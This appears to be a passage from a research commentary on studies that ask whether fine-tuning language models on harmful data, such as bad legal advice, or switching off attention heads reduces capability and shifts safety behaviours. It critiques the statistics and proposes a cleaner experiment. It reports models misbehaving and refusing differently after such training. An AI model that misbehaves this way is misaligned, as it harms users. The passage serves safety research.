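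The weak correlations are less informative about how capability relates to safety in general. Six of the eight models changed by less than 2 points on average, and a correlation over such a narrow range can't show what a large change in capability would do. The three benchmarks may also not measure the ability that matters, such as remembering everyday facts. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully ruled out capability loss as an explanation.

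### 104 variants of eight models

The 104 variants are not independent, because results depend heavily on the starting model. With the same 13 datasets, the average shift over all eight behaviours was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. If variants of one model correlate at 0.5, the 104 variants are equivalent to about 15 independent models under the formula for related models. The correlation of −0.27 would then have a 95% interval from roughly −0.69 to 0.28.

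Averaging over the datasets leaves eight points, one for each starting model, so the analysis has all the problems of a small panel again. The correlation between the change in capability and the average shift is −0.66 across those eight points, but it weakens to −0.24 without Ministral-3-14B. Subtracting each starting model's average from its variants' values before calculating the correlation would avoid mixing differences between models with differences between datasets.

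Interventions also rarely change one capability at a time. Fine-tuning on bad legal advice lowered the science score by 10.6 points and the maths score by 5.6. The eight behaviours moved together too, and a single dimension explained 77.5% of the variation in their shifts. Someone running a regression on these variants could therefore conclude that losing science ability makes models misbehave, when the bad legal advice caused both changes. The researchers randomise or choose the training data, not the capability, so only the effect of the data has a clear causal interpretation.

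An effect may not carry over to another model, even within one family. On WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, switching off the five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the biology score by 0.5 points. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off a single head lowered it by 30.5 points, to about the level of guessing. Switching off that head also lowered the MMLU score by 21.3 points but hardly affected most tests in other formats. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head handles multiple-choice knowledge questions, not hazardous knowledge.

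A technical difference can have the same effect. Domingues and colleagues' fine-tuning method adjusted attention in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, because the other 48 work differently. They suggest this may be why the model barely changed. If so, its score of 0.001 reflects a weaker intervention rather than a safer model.

A more direct experiment would weaken one capability without any harmful training data and then measure safety. Researchers could start with the maths heads, because removing them greatly reduces maths ability but has little other effect on the general benchmarks. Bair and colleagues did not test whether removing them also changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. If it did, the cause might be that the same heads are involved in refusing, rather than the loss of maths ability. Researchers could check by weakening maths in a second way, such as fine-tuning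 on harmless wrong answers, and seeing whether refusals change by a similar amount for each point of maths lost. They would then need to repeat both experiments in several model families, and the sample size would again be the number of models.
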